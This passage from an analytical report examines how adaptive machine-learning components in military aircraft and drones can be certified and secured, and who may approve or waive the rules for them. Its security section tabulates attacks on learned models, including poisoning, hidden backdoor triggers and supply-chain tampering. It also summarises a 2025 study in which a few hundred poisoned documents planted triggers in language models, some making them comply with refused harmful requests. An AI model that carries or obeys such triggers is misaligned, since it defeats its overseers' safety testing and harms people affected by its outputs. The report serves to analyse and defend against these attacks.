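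The conclusion follows only if the certificate specifies exact parameter values. If it specifies permitted ranges, it lapses when a parameter leaves its range. However, the authority must then accept the worst model within those ranges, which is much harder than accepting one good model.

### Certifying the learning rule

One reply is to certify the rule by which the system learns, together with bounds on what it may alter. NASA's experiments on an F-15 used a rule of roughly this form:

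rate of change of parameter = −G × (error × input + L × size of error × parameter)

G sets the speed of learning. The first product moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and the second pulls it back towards zero. Suppose that the input never exceeds 1 in size, L is 2 and the parameter starts at zero. If the parameter reaches 0.5, the second product is at least as large as the first, so the parameter cannot grow further. For the same reason, it cannot fall below −0.5. The parameter therefore stays between −0.5 and 0.5 on every possible flight, apart from a slight overshoot because a computer works in steps.

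Besides a bound, Wilkinson and colleagues would require developers to prove that learning is stable and settles within a stated time, and to list the assumptions behind the proof, such as that the computer updates the parameters continuously. Monitors should check those assumptions in flight. The system should ignore very small errors so that it does not learn from noise, and it should switch on and off without a jolt. They concede that some of the necessary tools did not exist, including a way to measure how much of the range of learnable states a set of tests had covered.

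Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, prefers a separate safety argument for each system. He thinks standards work well in conservative fields, where they can build on experience, but probably less well where innovation outpaces it. A safety case could include a proof about the learning rule as evidence, but it would also need an argument that the proved property is enough for safe flight. NASA's flights show that such a property can fall far short of that.

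### NASA's learning F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flew on a heavily modified two-seat F-15 with canards, extra control surfaces ahead of its wings. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's movements with those of an ideal aircraft and corrected the difference. Three small neural networks added their own corrections to the pitch, roll and yaw commands. Together, the networks had 23 adjustable parameters, compared with millions in an image recogniser, and could update them 80 times a second.

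The designers limited the parameters and set dead zones, ranges of small errors that the networks ignored. They flew a healthy aircraft in a simulator, recorded its errors and made the dead zones 20% larger than those errors, so that the networks would learn only when something was wrong.

No part of the aircraft really failed. In one test, software froze the left half of the horizontal tail, which halved the response to a pitch command and made the aircraft roll at the same time. Two pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 to 10, where lower is better and anything below 4 is good. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings for precise tracking:

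| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from neutral | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from neutral | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The networks generally improved the pitch response, but in two of pilot B's three flights the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as he tried to correct it. Pilot A's own rating with the networks off improved from 5 to 3 between his first and second attempts, because he was learning too. With so few flights, it is hard to separate the networks' learning from the pilots'.

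Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one parameter, which fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. A larger value of another parameter would have cancelled the effect, but that parameter had hardly changed because its dead zone, which was meant to prevent bad learning, had screened out every error during the task.

The design came with a mathematical proof that errors and parameters would stay bounded. The rocking did not contradict the proof, since an aircraft can rock within bounds and still be very hard to fly. Certifying the learning rule would require proving that the aircraft handles well, and good handling is much harder to define than boundedness.

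### Better stability that kept changing

In another test, software changed the movement of the canards to make the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth measured the phase margin, which is the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, expressed as an angle. With a mild failure, the margin was 47 degrees whether the networks were on or off. With the most severe failure tested in both conditions, it was 17 degrees with the networks off and 46 degrees with them on. The networks thus made a large difference in the sort of emergency that justifies learning in service.

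But the parameters did not settle. They changed again when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the ideal response more closely, but continued learning was reducing another safety margin, at high frequencies. The networks adapted only to reduce errors and had no measurement of how close the aircraft was to instability.

This also makes the 46-degree figure harder to interpret. The standard calculation assumes a system that does not change, so Bosworth fixed the parameters at their average values over the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The result applies to the controller with those fixed values, and the aircraft might have had a different margin a few turns later.

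NASA then redesigned the networks. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found that one of the original inputs rose and fell with the error the networks were meant to remove. The networks' commands also took about a twentieth of a second to reach the flight computers. This delay left an error that learning could not eliminate, so the parameter kept growing. Its growth made the aircraft oscillate, which increased the error and made the parameter grow faster.

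The engineers replaced that input, reduced the dead zones and slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres. With the tail surface frozen at neutral, the average rating for precise tracking, where lower is better, was 4 without networks, 5 with the original ones and 3 with the new ones. The largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 to 7 degrees a second. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The improvement supports certifying learning rules in principle, because the aircraft flew better with a better rule. However, the engineers found the old rule's fault by testing it in flight.

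### Certifying only the outer limits

Another approach is to certify the limits around the learning instead of the learning itself, as in run-time assurance. The F-15 had such limits on its speed, height, attitude and acceleration. If the aircraft exceeded one, the flight computers disconnected the networks and returned to the conventional controller.

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a network that suddenly commanded a violent pull-up. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. A monitor therefore has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, which is the problem the switching rule addresses.

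The engineers added a "floating limiter", which lets commands change quickly within a moving window. If a command keeps pushing in one direction, it reaches the window's slow-moving edge. The limiter then slows the command and stops the networks from learning. If the pushing continues for a fraction of a second, the conventional controller takes over. With the limiter, the acceleration in the same simulated failure peaked at about 2.3 g.

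To check the structure, the team simulated a runaway command at every half-second of a manoeuvre, which meant 40 simulations for a 20-second manoeuvre. Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded twice the design limit in one case. With the limiter, it stayed well below 80% of the design limit. The main attraction of certifying only the limits is that this evidence does not depend on what the networks have learned.

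Outer limits depend on a fallback that can fly the aircraft. The F-15's conventional controller could do so after every simulated failure, though only barely in the worst case. After real damage it might not be able to, and a monitor that disconnected the networks would then hand control to a system that could not keep the aircraft flying. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that some adaptive controllers may have no usable backup for this reason. Outer limits therefore work least well in emergencies, when learning is most valuable.

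Learning in service can change how often, from one flight to the next, the monitor must intervene to keep the convoy drone out of its keep-out zone. The drone should at least count these interventions and stop learning if they become more frequent, much as the F-15's limiter halted learning when a command exceeded its limit.

### Testing each learned state before it takes effect

A system can also learn in the background and use what it has learned only after that has passed a test. The F-15 could not have done this, because its networks had to help within seconds. This approach is more practical for image recognition. In 2023 Goodman and colleagues designed such a system for the US Navy. They wanted to track activity automatically on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships, eventually using images like those from the cameras that record launches and landings.

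Their design has several recognisers and a manager that weighs their answers. Each recogniser keeps two sets of parameters, one in reserve and one that continues to learn. The newly learned set replaces the reserve set only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserve set either fails them or performs worse. A separate setting determines whether a person must also approve the replacement. The system learns in service only when this approval is switched off; otherwise, the design produces updates.

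The design also includes a "certifier", which would simulate the images the ship is likely to encounter next and estimate how long the system will keep meeting its requirements. A certificate could then have an expiry date based on that estimate.

Goodman and colleagues ran their experiments on small pictures of handwritten digits, which they rotated to imitate a changing environment, so the tests were far removed from conditions on a carrier. A recogniser trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees identified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120. When the digits rotated slowly, accuracy was higher with retraining than without it, but retraining made no significant difference when they rotated quickly. Goodman and colleagues left the certifier for future work, so the 2023 results support the monitoring and retraining but not the certification.

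The hardest part of this approach is obtaining correct labels for the test. The system could not measure its accuracy on live images, so it relied on indirect signs such as its own confidence. It also added confidently labelled images to its training data. Suppose the convoy drone confidently labels a new kind of bus as a tank. It would train on that mistake and become more confident in it. Testing the drone on a stored set of old images would show whether it had catastrophic forgetting, but would not reveal this mistake if the set contained no buses of that kind.

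### The British notice and the Political Declaration

The Military Aviation Authority's notice of October 2025 recommends fixed models for early applications of machine learning. It warns that adaptive systems in safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until people better understand how to assure them. The notice replaced the Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), which gave no specific advice on adaptive systems.

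This is a warning, not a ban. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), which the regulator was still updating in August 2026, such notices are not regulatory requirements. For uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification, the 2025 notice even suggests compensating for the missing assurance with a "safety net" design, manual overrides, a "kill" switch or restrictions on use, most of which the F-15 had.

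The notice describes adaptive systems as systems that can adjust their behaviour using real-time feedback. Read literally, this description includes any autopilot that corrects its course. A definition based on changes to parameters would separate the systems that are hard to certify from those that regulators have approved for decades.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department first issued in February 2023, assumes that armed forces may use self-learning systems. It says states should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes the guidelines as not legally binding.

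The original wording, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, said only that such systems should be subject to a monitoring process for this purpose, which a state could have met by installing a monitor. The revised text is a stronger commitment because it makes the state responsible for the result, but it still does not specify how much evidence is enough or what to do if a feature has degraded.

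Whether learning can weaken a critical safety feature depends on what the feature is. On the F-15, the limiter ran on computers outside the networks' control, so learning could not weaken it, and engineers could check it as they would any other software. If the feature is the recogniser's ability to tell a bus from a tank, it depends on the parameters that learning changes, and monitoring it requires labelled images, which are scarce in combat.

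The two documents are compatible, because the British regulator is advising developers on what they can expect to get approved, while the Declaration sets a goal for states that field such systems. But a state could meet the Declaration's clause and still have too little evidence for a certificate, because showing that a safety feature is no worse than before does not show that it was good enough originally.

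### When a fleet learns different things

The ratings for the frozen tail surface are also relevant to fleets. Apart from an initial jolt, the aircraft should have responded similarly to all three versions of the failure. Yet the networks learned different parameters, and the roll ratings with pilot B were 7, 7 and 4. The networks learned from the aircraft's movements, which depended partly on how each pilot used the stick.

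Suppose the army's 200 drones each fly 150 hours without entering the keep-out zone. If all of them carry the same frozen autopilot, the army has 30,000 hours of evidence and can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below one breach in 10,000 hours. If each autopilot has learned something different and the army cannot show that the differences are harmless, it has only 150 hours of evidence for each drone. At the same confidence, that supports a claim of less than one breach in 50 hours, and only if the drone stopped changing before the count began.

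The fleet can still provide evidence about the learning rule. If the army tests all 200 drones after a month and finds every recogniser acceptable, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rule produces an unacceptable one less than 1.5% of the time. This claim holds only if the drones learned independently, which they did not if they all patrolled the same few roads. Testing is also expensive, because 300 passes over tanks for each drone means 60,000 passes in total. Even a rule that is 98.5% reliable could leave three drones with unacceptable recognisers in the fleet, and nobody would know which three.

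The one advantage of divergence is that drones which have learned different things may not all miss the same tank, as drones with identical recognisers would. An army could get this benefit more safely by certifying two or three frozen models and distributing them across the fleet.

If drones learn separately, the army needs a record of what each one had learned by any given moment. Whenever the networks were engaged, NASA saved their signals, which helped engineers find the parameter that caused the rocking. After an accident, investigators could reload a drone's saved parameters and repeat its decision, but they would be unlikely to trace the accident to a single parameter among millions.

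The simplest way to keep a fleet uniform is to restore the certified parameters after each flight. This suits a controller that learns to cope with damage, because ground crew will repair the aircraft before it flies again. But a recogniser that learns to find tanks under trees would lose what it had learned while still needing it on later flights.

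## Security: failures caused by an adversary

Restoring the certified parameters after each flight would also remove anything an enemy had taught the drone. But most of the evidence gathered for the drone so far concerns accidental failures. More tests of the same kind cannot provide a security argument, which has to cover failures that an adversary causes deliberately.

### Random failures and chosen failures

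A safety test estimates an average. If P(x) is again the probability of meeting image x, and f(x) is 1 when the recogniser fails on that image and 0 when it succeeds, then

failure rate = sum over all images of P(x) × f(x).

When an enemy chooses the image, security depends on whether the recogniser fails on any image and whether the enemy can find and produce such an image, not on P(x).

Suppose the recogniser misses every tank under one unusual pattern of netting, which one tank in 10,000 carries. The pattern adds 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate, and 300 test passes have a 3% chance of including it. If the enemy discovers the pattern and puts it on every tank, the miss rate rises to 100%. With 30,000 passes, the testers would probably encounter the pattern and correct the weakness, but the enemy could then look for a rarer pattern.

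Redundancy gives less protection against an adversary than against chance failures. A drone's camera and radar may rarely both miss the same tank by chance, but an enemy who can defeat both will defeat them at the same time.

A security argument therefore starts from a threat model, a description of what the attacker can see, reach and change. For the drone, the team might assume that the enemy controls what stands beside the road and has captured one drone, but cannot enter the depot. The team then argues that nobody with those powers can cause the hazard. Proofs are more useful here than statistics, because a proof about every input in a range holds whoever chooses the input. Armies can also ask skilled people to attack the system. If they find no weakness in two weeks, that is useful evidence, but the team cannot derive a failure rate from it.

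### Attacks on learned components

| Attack | What it is | Example | Why ordinary tests may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading input | Something the sensor receives in use that makes an intact model give a wrong answer | A pattern that makes a tank look like a lorry to the recogniser | The testers have never seen the pattern |
| Poisoned training data | Examples that an attacker adds or alters so that the model learns something false | Wrongly labelled pictures of a new tank | The attacker may have reached the test data too |
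| Hidden trigger, or backdoor | A response that appears only with a particular cue, often planted by poisoning | Any vehicle with a certain emblem gets the label "civilian" | The cue is absent from the test images |
| Supply-chain compromise | Interference with data, software, models or hardware that developers get from others | Someone alters the model file on its way to the depot | The testers examined a different copy |

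Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, so an independent test has a fair chance of revealing it. A hidden trigger is worse for the safety case, because the model can pass every test and still fail whenever an adversary activates the trigger.

Attackers can also target the monitoring. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) warns of adversaries who flood a system with junk data or raise the cost of monitoring it. An enemy could, for example, repeatedly set off the drone's drift alarm with odd but harmless objects until crews ignored it.

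### The poisoning study of October 2025

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that poisoning becomes harder as the training data grow, because clean examples increasingly outnumber the bad ones. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received more text, up to about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

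The researchers then gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the phrase, and measured how much less predictable the phrase made its output. On their scale, a rise of 50 means visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500 it worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, which was 0.00016% for the largest model with 250 documents.

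The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. For one 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model behaved normally without the trigger, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

The study has limits that matter for military use. It covered only text models and simple behaviours. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger. The researchers did not test whether triggers planted in early training survive the safety training that commercial models later receive, and Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study also does not show that 250 pictures would corrupt a vehicle recogniser, and the number might be 20 or 20,000.

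A large data set is not necessarily safe from poisoning. Suppose 250 poisoned images are enough for an attack to succeed, and analysts inspect 1,000 images at random. If the set contains 100,000 images, they have a 92% chance of drawing at least one poisoned image, though they may not recognise it. If it contains 10 million, the chance is about 2.5%. To get back to 92%, they would have to inspect 100 times as many images, even though the attacker has poisoned no more than before.

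Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty has been getting material into a training set, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. Both points favour an army that trains on pictures from its own test ranges. They offer less reassurance about pictures taken over enemy territory, or about a language model trained on public web pages, especially if the army that buys it cannot inspect the data.

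### Retraining as a way in

The woodland update described earlier relied on images that drones sent back from operations. The enemy decides what many of those images show. It can park vehicles where drones will photograph them and mislead the analysts who study the images. An army therefore has the least reason to trust images of new enemy equipment, even though it needs those images most.

Britain's MOD requires teams to assure and record the provenance of data from collection until the AI receives them. This helps protect against someone who inserts or alters files. But even a perfect record shows only that a particular drone took a picture at a particular time and place, and the enemy may have staged the scene. Regression tests also offer limited protection, because they use cases the team already knows. If new test images come from the same flights as the new training images, the enemy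 may have influenced both.

Frequent updates give an enemy more chances to poison a model. Suppose the enemy tries to poison every update, and inspection stops 99% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in a year is 1% with a single update and 41% with weekly updates, even if it learns nothing from its failures. But if the model is frozen for a year, a pattern known to mislead it will keep working all year. An army deciding how often to update therefore has to judge whether its enemy is better placed to poison updates or to use misleading inputs.

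Learning in service removes the inspection unless the system tests each new state before using it. The American guide notes that how adversaries can attack a model depends partly on when the organisation stops its learning, and calls this choice an operational risk decision.

### What an authorisation to operate covers

In the US military, a system must not begin operating without a security approval called an authorisation to operate (ATO). A senior person, the authorising official, decides whether the system's remaining cybersecurity risk is acceptable. The decision applies within a stated boundary.

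Under the guide, the computers and software that host an AI model need an authorisation to operate (ATO), but the model does not need its own. The team assesses the model separately and adds the evidence to the host's file. This evidence includes where the model came from, how it was trained, and the results of scans and tests. Weapon systems follow the same process. Adding a model to an approved system does not usually require a new authorisation, though the authorising official can demand one, and a change in risk should lead to one.

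Under this arrangement, the convoy drone might keep its ATO after a supplier provides a new model, even though the team would have to redo almost all the drone's safety evidence. An ATO is also not evidence that the recogniser finds tanks, because the guide states that authorising officials are not responsible for model performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions.

The checks suit conventional software better than learned models. A vulnerability scan looks for known software flaws, which do not include a trigger learned from poisoned data. An integrity check can show that nobody has altered a file since its developers approved it, but the trigger was already in the file at that point. The guide does call for checks on the data and for tests in realistic contested conditions, but it states that there is no single answer to how much security evidence is enough.

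### Continuous authorisation

The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) lets some systems replace the periodic renewal of an ordinary ATO with constant supervision. The official must show that the organisation continuously monitors its security controls, can respond to attacks in or near real time, and builds software through an approved secure process. Scanning and patching alone do not count as active defence.

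A continuous authorisation has no expiry date. The department can revoke it, for example after a security incident caused by poor practice or if monitoring reveals weak security. The underlying ATO stays in place, so a system that loses its continuous authorisation does not necessarily have to stop operating.

This suits software that changes every week, including retrained models. However, a dashboard that reports on access controls and missing patches will not reveal that newly collected images were staged. In July 2025 the guide still listed the criteria for giving AI systems this status as future work. Two months later the Department of War (2025) announced a new construct for managing cyber risk, with automated monitoring and a "constant ATO posture", and criticised the previous framework for its static checklists. The instruction behind that framework was still on the Department's public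 policy list in July 2026.

### What JSP 936 asks

Paragraphs 195 to 197 of the British directive require teams to analyse AI-specific security risks, such as poisoning, as early as practicable and to include them in the relevant safety cases. The analysis must cover both conventional attacks and attempts to make the AI give wrong answers. Paragraph 202 extends the duty on data sources to everything used in training and testing, including the ministry's own data, partly to exclude weaknesses that an adversary has introduced.

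Covering safety and security in one case is better than separating them, as the Americans do, because the person who accepts the risk can see that a poisoned image could also make a convoy drive into a tank. But paragraph 195 suggests that systems may need to defend and monitor themselves "with minimal manual interference". If a drone changes its own software to defend itself, it may end up in a configuration that nobody has tested for safety.

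### Section 1512 and its implementation

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and governance. The policy must address threats including model tampering, model copying, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files. It must also cover security throughout a system's life, recognised industry frameworks, staff training, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

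Section 1512 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) does not name data poisoning, although its references to supply-chain attacks and corruption could include it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists poisoning under section 1512, but the word appears in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Section 1513 orders a security framework for contractors' AI. The Pentagon must turn that framework into contract requirements after weighing the drawbacks of slower development.

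There is little public evidence of implementation. A month after the June deadline, the department's list contained the 2025 guide but no separate policy under section 1512. Some of its memos are open only to cardholders, so a restricted policy may exist. The Pentagon also had to give Congress a report on its AI security practices by 31 August 2026, but the act does not require it to publish the report. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports new plans for training the cyber workforce.

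Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, sees AI security as an area where Congress and a risk-tolerant Pentagon appear to agree. If they do agree, the gap in the public record may result more from secrecy or delay than from opposition.

### An urgent patch without its safety tests

Suppose engineers find a flaw in the software that prepares the drone's images, which an attacker could use to blank out vehicles. A patch is ready, but the safety regression tests take a week. The American guide tells owners to apply patches and to retest the model after fixing the software around it. MOD also wants evidence of continued performance after a substantive change. In an emergency, there may be time only to apply the patch before the next flight.

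Assume that one convoy that week will have a tank ahead, and that the recogniser normally misses 1% of tanks. The team estimates a 20% chance that the enemy will use the flaw against that convoy, in which case the drone will certainly miss the tank. The team also estimates a 5% chance that the patch has damaged the recogniser so badly that it misses half of all tanks.

| Choice for the week | Chance that the convoy gets no warning |
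|---|---|
| Fly without the patch | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8% |
| Fly with the untested patch | 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.5% |
| Ground the drones but send the convoys | 100% |

Patching first is by far the best choice here, and remains so unless the chance of an attack is below about 2.5%. That chance is the least reliable number in the calculation because it is a guess about an enemy's decision. Releasing the patch may increase the chance of an attack, since an enemy who obtains both versions can compare them to find the flaw, which remains in any unpatched drone.

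The team can also reduce the other risk within hours by running 10,000 stored images through the old and new software and comparing the scores. If no scores change, the patch probably hasn't affected recognition, and the fleet can operate while the flight tests are completed. If many change, the army can turn off the labels and have operators study the pictures. Returning to the old version, the usual remedy for a bad update, would bring back the flaw.

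An untested patch is riskier on the armed drone, because if it damages the recogniser, the drone might attack a bus. The army should install the patch and disable weapon release until the tests are complete. The safety and security officials should agree on such rules before an emergency, including an expiry date for permission to fly with an untested patch. Otherwise the security official may ground the drone until it is patched, and the safety official may then ground it because the patch is untested.

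Engineers cannot quickly patch a compromised model. They can return to a version trained before the suspect images arrived, provided they kept it and know which images went into each version. That older model may miss the enemy's newest tanks, and the army would have to accept this known weakness to avoid the compromised model's weakness, which it cannot measure.

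## Who may certify a military system, and who may waive the rules

The drone needs approval from more people than the security and safety officials who might disagree about a patch. Armies use "approved" for four different decisions, and a system can have one of these approvals without the others.

### Four kinds of approval

| Decision | Question | Main evidence | Who decides in Britain | Who decides in the United States |
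|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical certification | Does this configuration meet its requirements? | Safety case, tests and proofs | For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority | For aircraft, each service's airworthiness authority |
| Operational testing | Does it work for ordinary crews in realistic conditions? | Trials with military users | The services, after their own trials | The services' test agencies, overseen on major programmes by DOT&E |
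| Legal weapons review | Could forces use this weapon lawfully? | Intended use, effects and test results | Lawyers in the Ministry of Defence | Lawyers in the service that wants the weapon |
| Acceptance of risk | Is the remaining risk worth taking for this purpose? | The other three decisions, plus the mission | The senior officer responsible for the risk | Programme officials before fielding, then the commander |

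The armed drone could fail on any one of these. It might meet its limit on false attacks in the certification tests but have a screen that ordinary crews can't read in the rain. It might work well for them but carry a munition that a treaty bans. Even if it has the first three approvals, the commander should keep it on the ground on a night when refugees fill the road.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the legal review. A state that adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is bound by the protocol. The United States never ratified it but reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers must consider, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target, which for the armed drone depends on the recogniser's errors. No treaty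 sets a maximum error rate, so the lawyers have to judge whether the rate the testers measured is acceptable, and a review completed before the trials can only be provisional. Lawyers also advise on individual strikes, but that advice is separate from this review and concerns the target rather than the weapon system.

A commander's decision to accept a risk can be sound even though it adds no evidence about the system. Suppose the drone's certificate covers only summer, snow has fallen, and a convoy must leave tonight. If the convoy would otherwise travel without any warning system, the commander can reasonably send the drone, provided the drivers know that the absence of a warning doesn't show the route is safe. The soldiers who bear the risk are then no worse off than without the drone. With the armed drone, however, bus passengers bear much of the risk and gain nothing from the decision.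 A commander also cannot accept a risk that the law forbids.

A modification may reopen some of these decisions and leave others alone. For the armed drone, a sensible division might be this:

| Change | Certification | Operational testing | Legal review | Acceptance of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New processor | Repeat the tests on it | Short check | Stands | Stands if the results match |
| Recogniser retrained for woodland | Repeat | Repeat in woodland | Check the errors on civilian vehicles | Repeat |
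| Same model sent to the desert | Extend the operating domain | Repeat in the desert | Check the errors again | Repeat |
| Lorries added as targets | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

The move to the desert is the easiest to overlook, because nobody has changed the software and no engineer has to release anything. The commander's decision is by far the quickest to repeat, and under pressure it may be the only one that anyone repeats.

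### Britain: escalation by risk

In Britain, riskier projects generally need approval from more senior people. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), local teams manage most risks, but novel, higher-risk or contentious uses may need consideration or sign-off at very senior levels, including by ministers. Each of 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that the organisation has the processes to follow JSP 936 and submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence.

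These officers do not develop, test or certify AI systems, so a statement that the Army governs its AI well is not evidence that the drone can find tanks. For an aircraft, the team submits that evidence to the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of a safety organisation outside the three services. A team that cannot meet one of the Authority's regulations must ask the Authority for a waiver or exemption.

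The 2026 handbook from the Defence AI Centre is meant to connect the two levels. As Whittaker describes it, the handbook sets out what development teams, the officials responsible for projects, and RAISOs should each do, what evidence they need, and when they should refer a decision upwards. Teams fill in a short "model card" on a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and a "system card" on the whole system and its environment. The system card matters more for approval, because the same recogniser can go into a drone that warns convoys or one that attacks. The part of the handbook on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

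The weakness is a shortage of suitably qualified staff, which every RAISO identified in their statement as the greatest challenge. The UK Ministry of Defence calls its implementation "formative", and its report gives no figures for how many systems the process has stopped or changed.

### The United States: review by category

American rules depend more on the type of system. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Approval before fielding requires the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

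The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. It therefore requires senior review for the armed drone but not for the target-finding drone, even though mislabelling a bus could lead to the same deaths with either. Britain's approach could send both to a minister, but the directive's category is easier to enforce because nobody has to persuade a team that its own project is contentious.

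Rules of this kind need firm definitions, but international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them.

The rank of the person who may accept a safety risk also depends on the level of risk. A programme manager may accept a medium risk, but a high one goes to the service's top acquisition official. The criticality matrix discussed earlier rated unfinished work on the advisory drone as a medium risk and unfinished work on the armed drone as a high one, so the choice of control category helps determine who may accept the risk.

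By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until it has completed initial operational testing. The director of DOT&E, the operational test office, approves the test plans, then reports to the secretary and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system worked. The director cannot veto a weapon, but officials who field one after a bad report have to explain why. Britain has no equivalent office that must report to Parliament.

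NATO does not certify its members' weapons, but a common standard could let one member reuse another's evidence. In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, to help companies and institutions check that projects comply with international law and the Alliance's values. The board aimed to finish within the year. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO was still calling for an Alliance-wide "landscape" for testing and verification. Even with a finished standard, an ally could reuse the convoy drone's results only for similar roads, vehicles and weather, and secrecy might keep it from seeing the images behind them.

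### The January strategy and the power to waive

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). It orders the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries from suppliers so that new commercial models can be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects buyers to give more weight to how often a supplier updates its models.

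The "30-day rule" requires the arrangement to *enable* deployment within 30 days, so a programme could receive a model on time and still keep it away from targeting until testers had finished. But the strategy also lists test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate among possible "blockers", and requires officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, by Lopez, reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks".

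This power covers only non-statutory rules, so the board cannot cancel the operational testing that Congress requires for major programmes. But most of the rules discussed so far are not statutes. The 2024 manual on testing AI, the guidebooks and Directive 3000.09 are the department's own documents, and the strategy does not exempt any of them from the board's power.

The directive has its own, narrower waiver. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary may waive the senior review but not the legal review. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues describe this duty as covering waivers of the directive, so Congress might not be told if the board instead waived the testing manual for the armed drone.

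The two officials who hold these powers also have a reason to use them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the under secretary for research runs the board and is one of the reviewers. Both receive monthly reports from the AI office on how fast the priority projects are deploying. An official can oversee deployment speed and still use these powers honestly, but the reports count days saved, and no comparable figure exists for the errors that a cancelled test would have found. In British military aviation, the regulator decides on waivers of its own rules and has no delivery target.

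Later proposals could concentrate authority further. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed systems, with its own powers to buy equipment, to be in initial operation by October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If the command bought drones, used them and accepted their risks, it would need outside testers. A separate memo is meant to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

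### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

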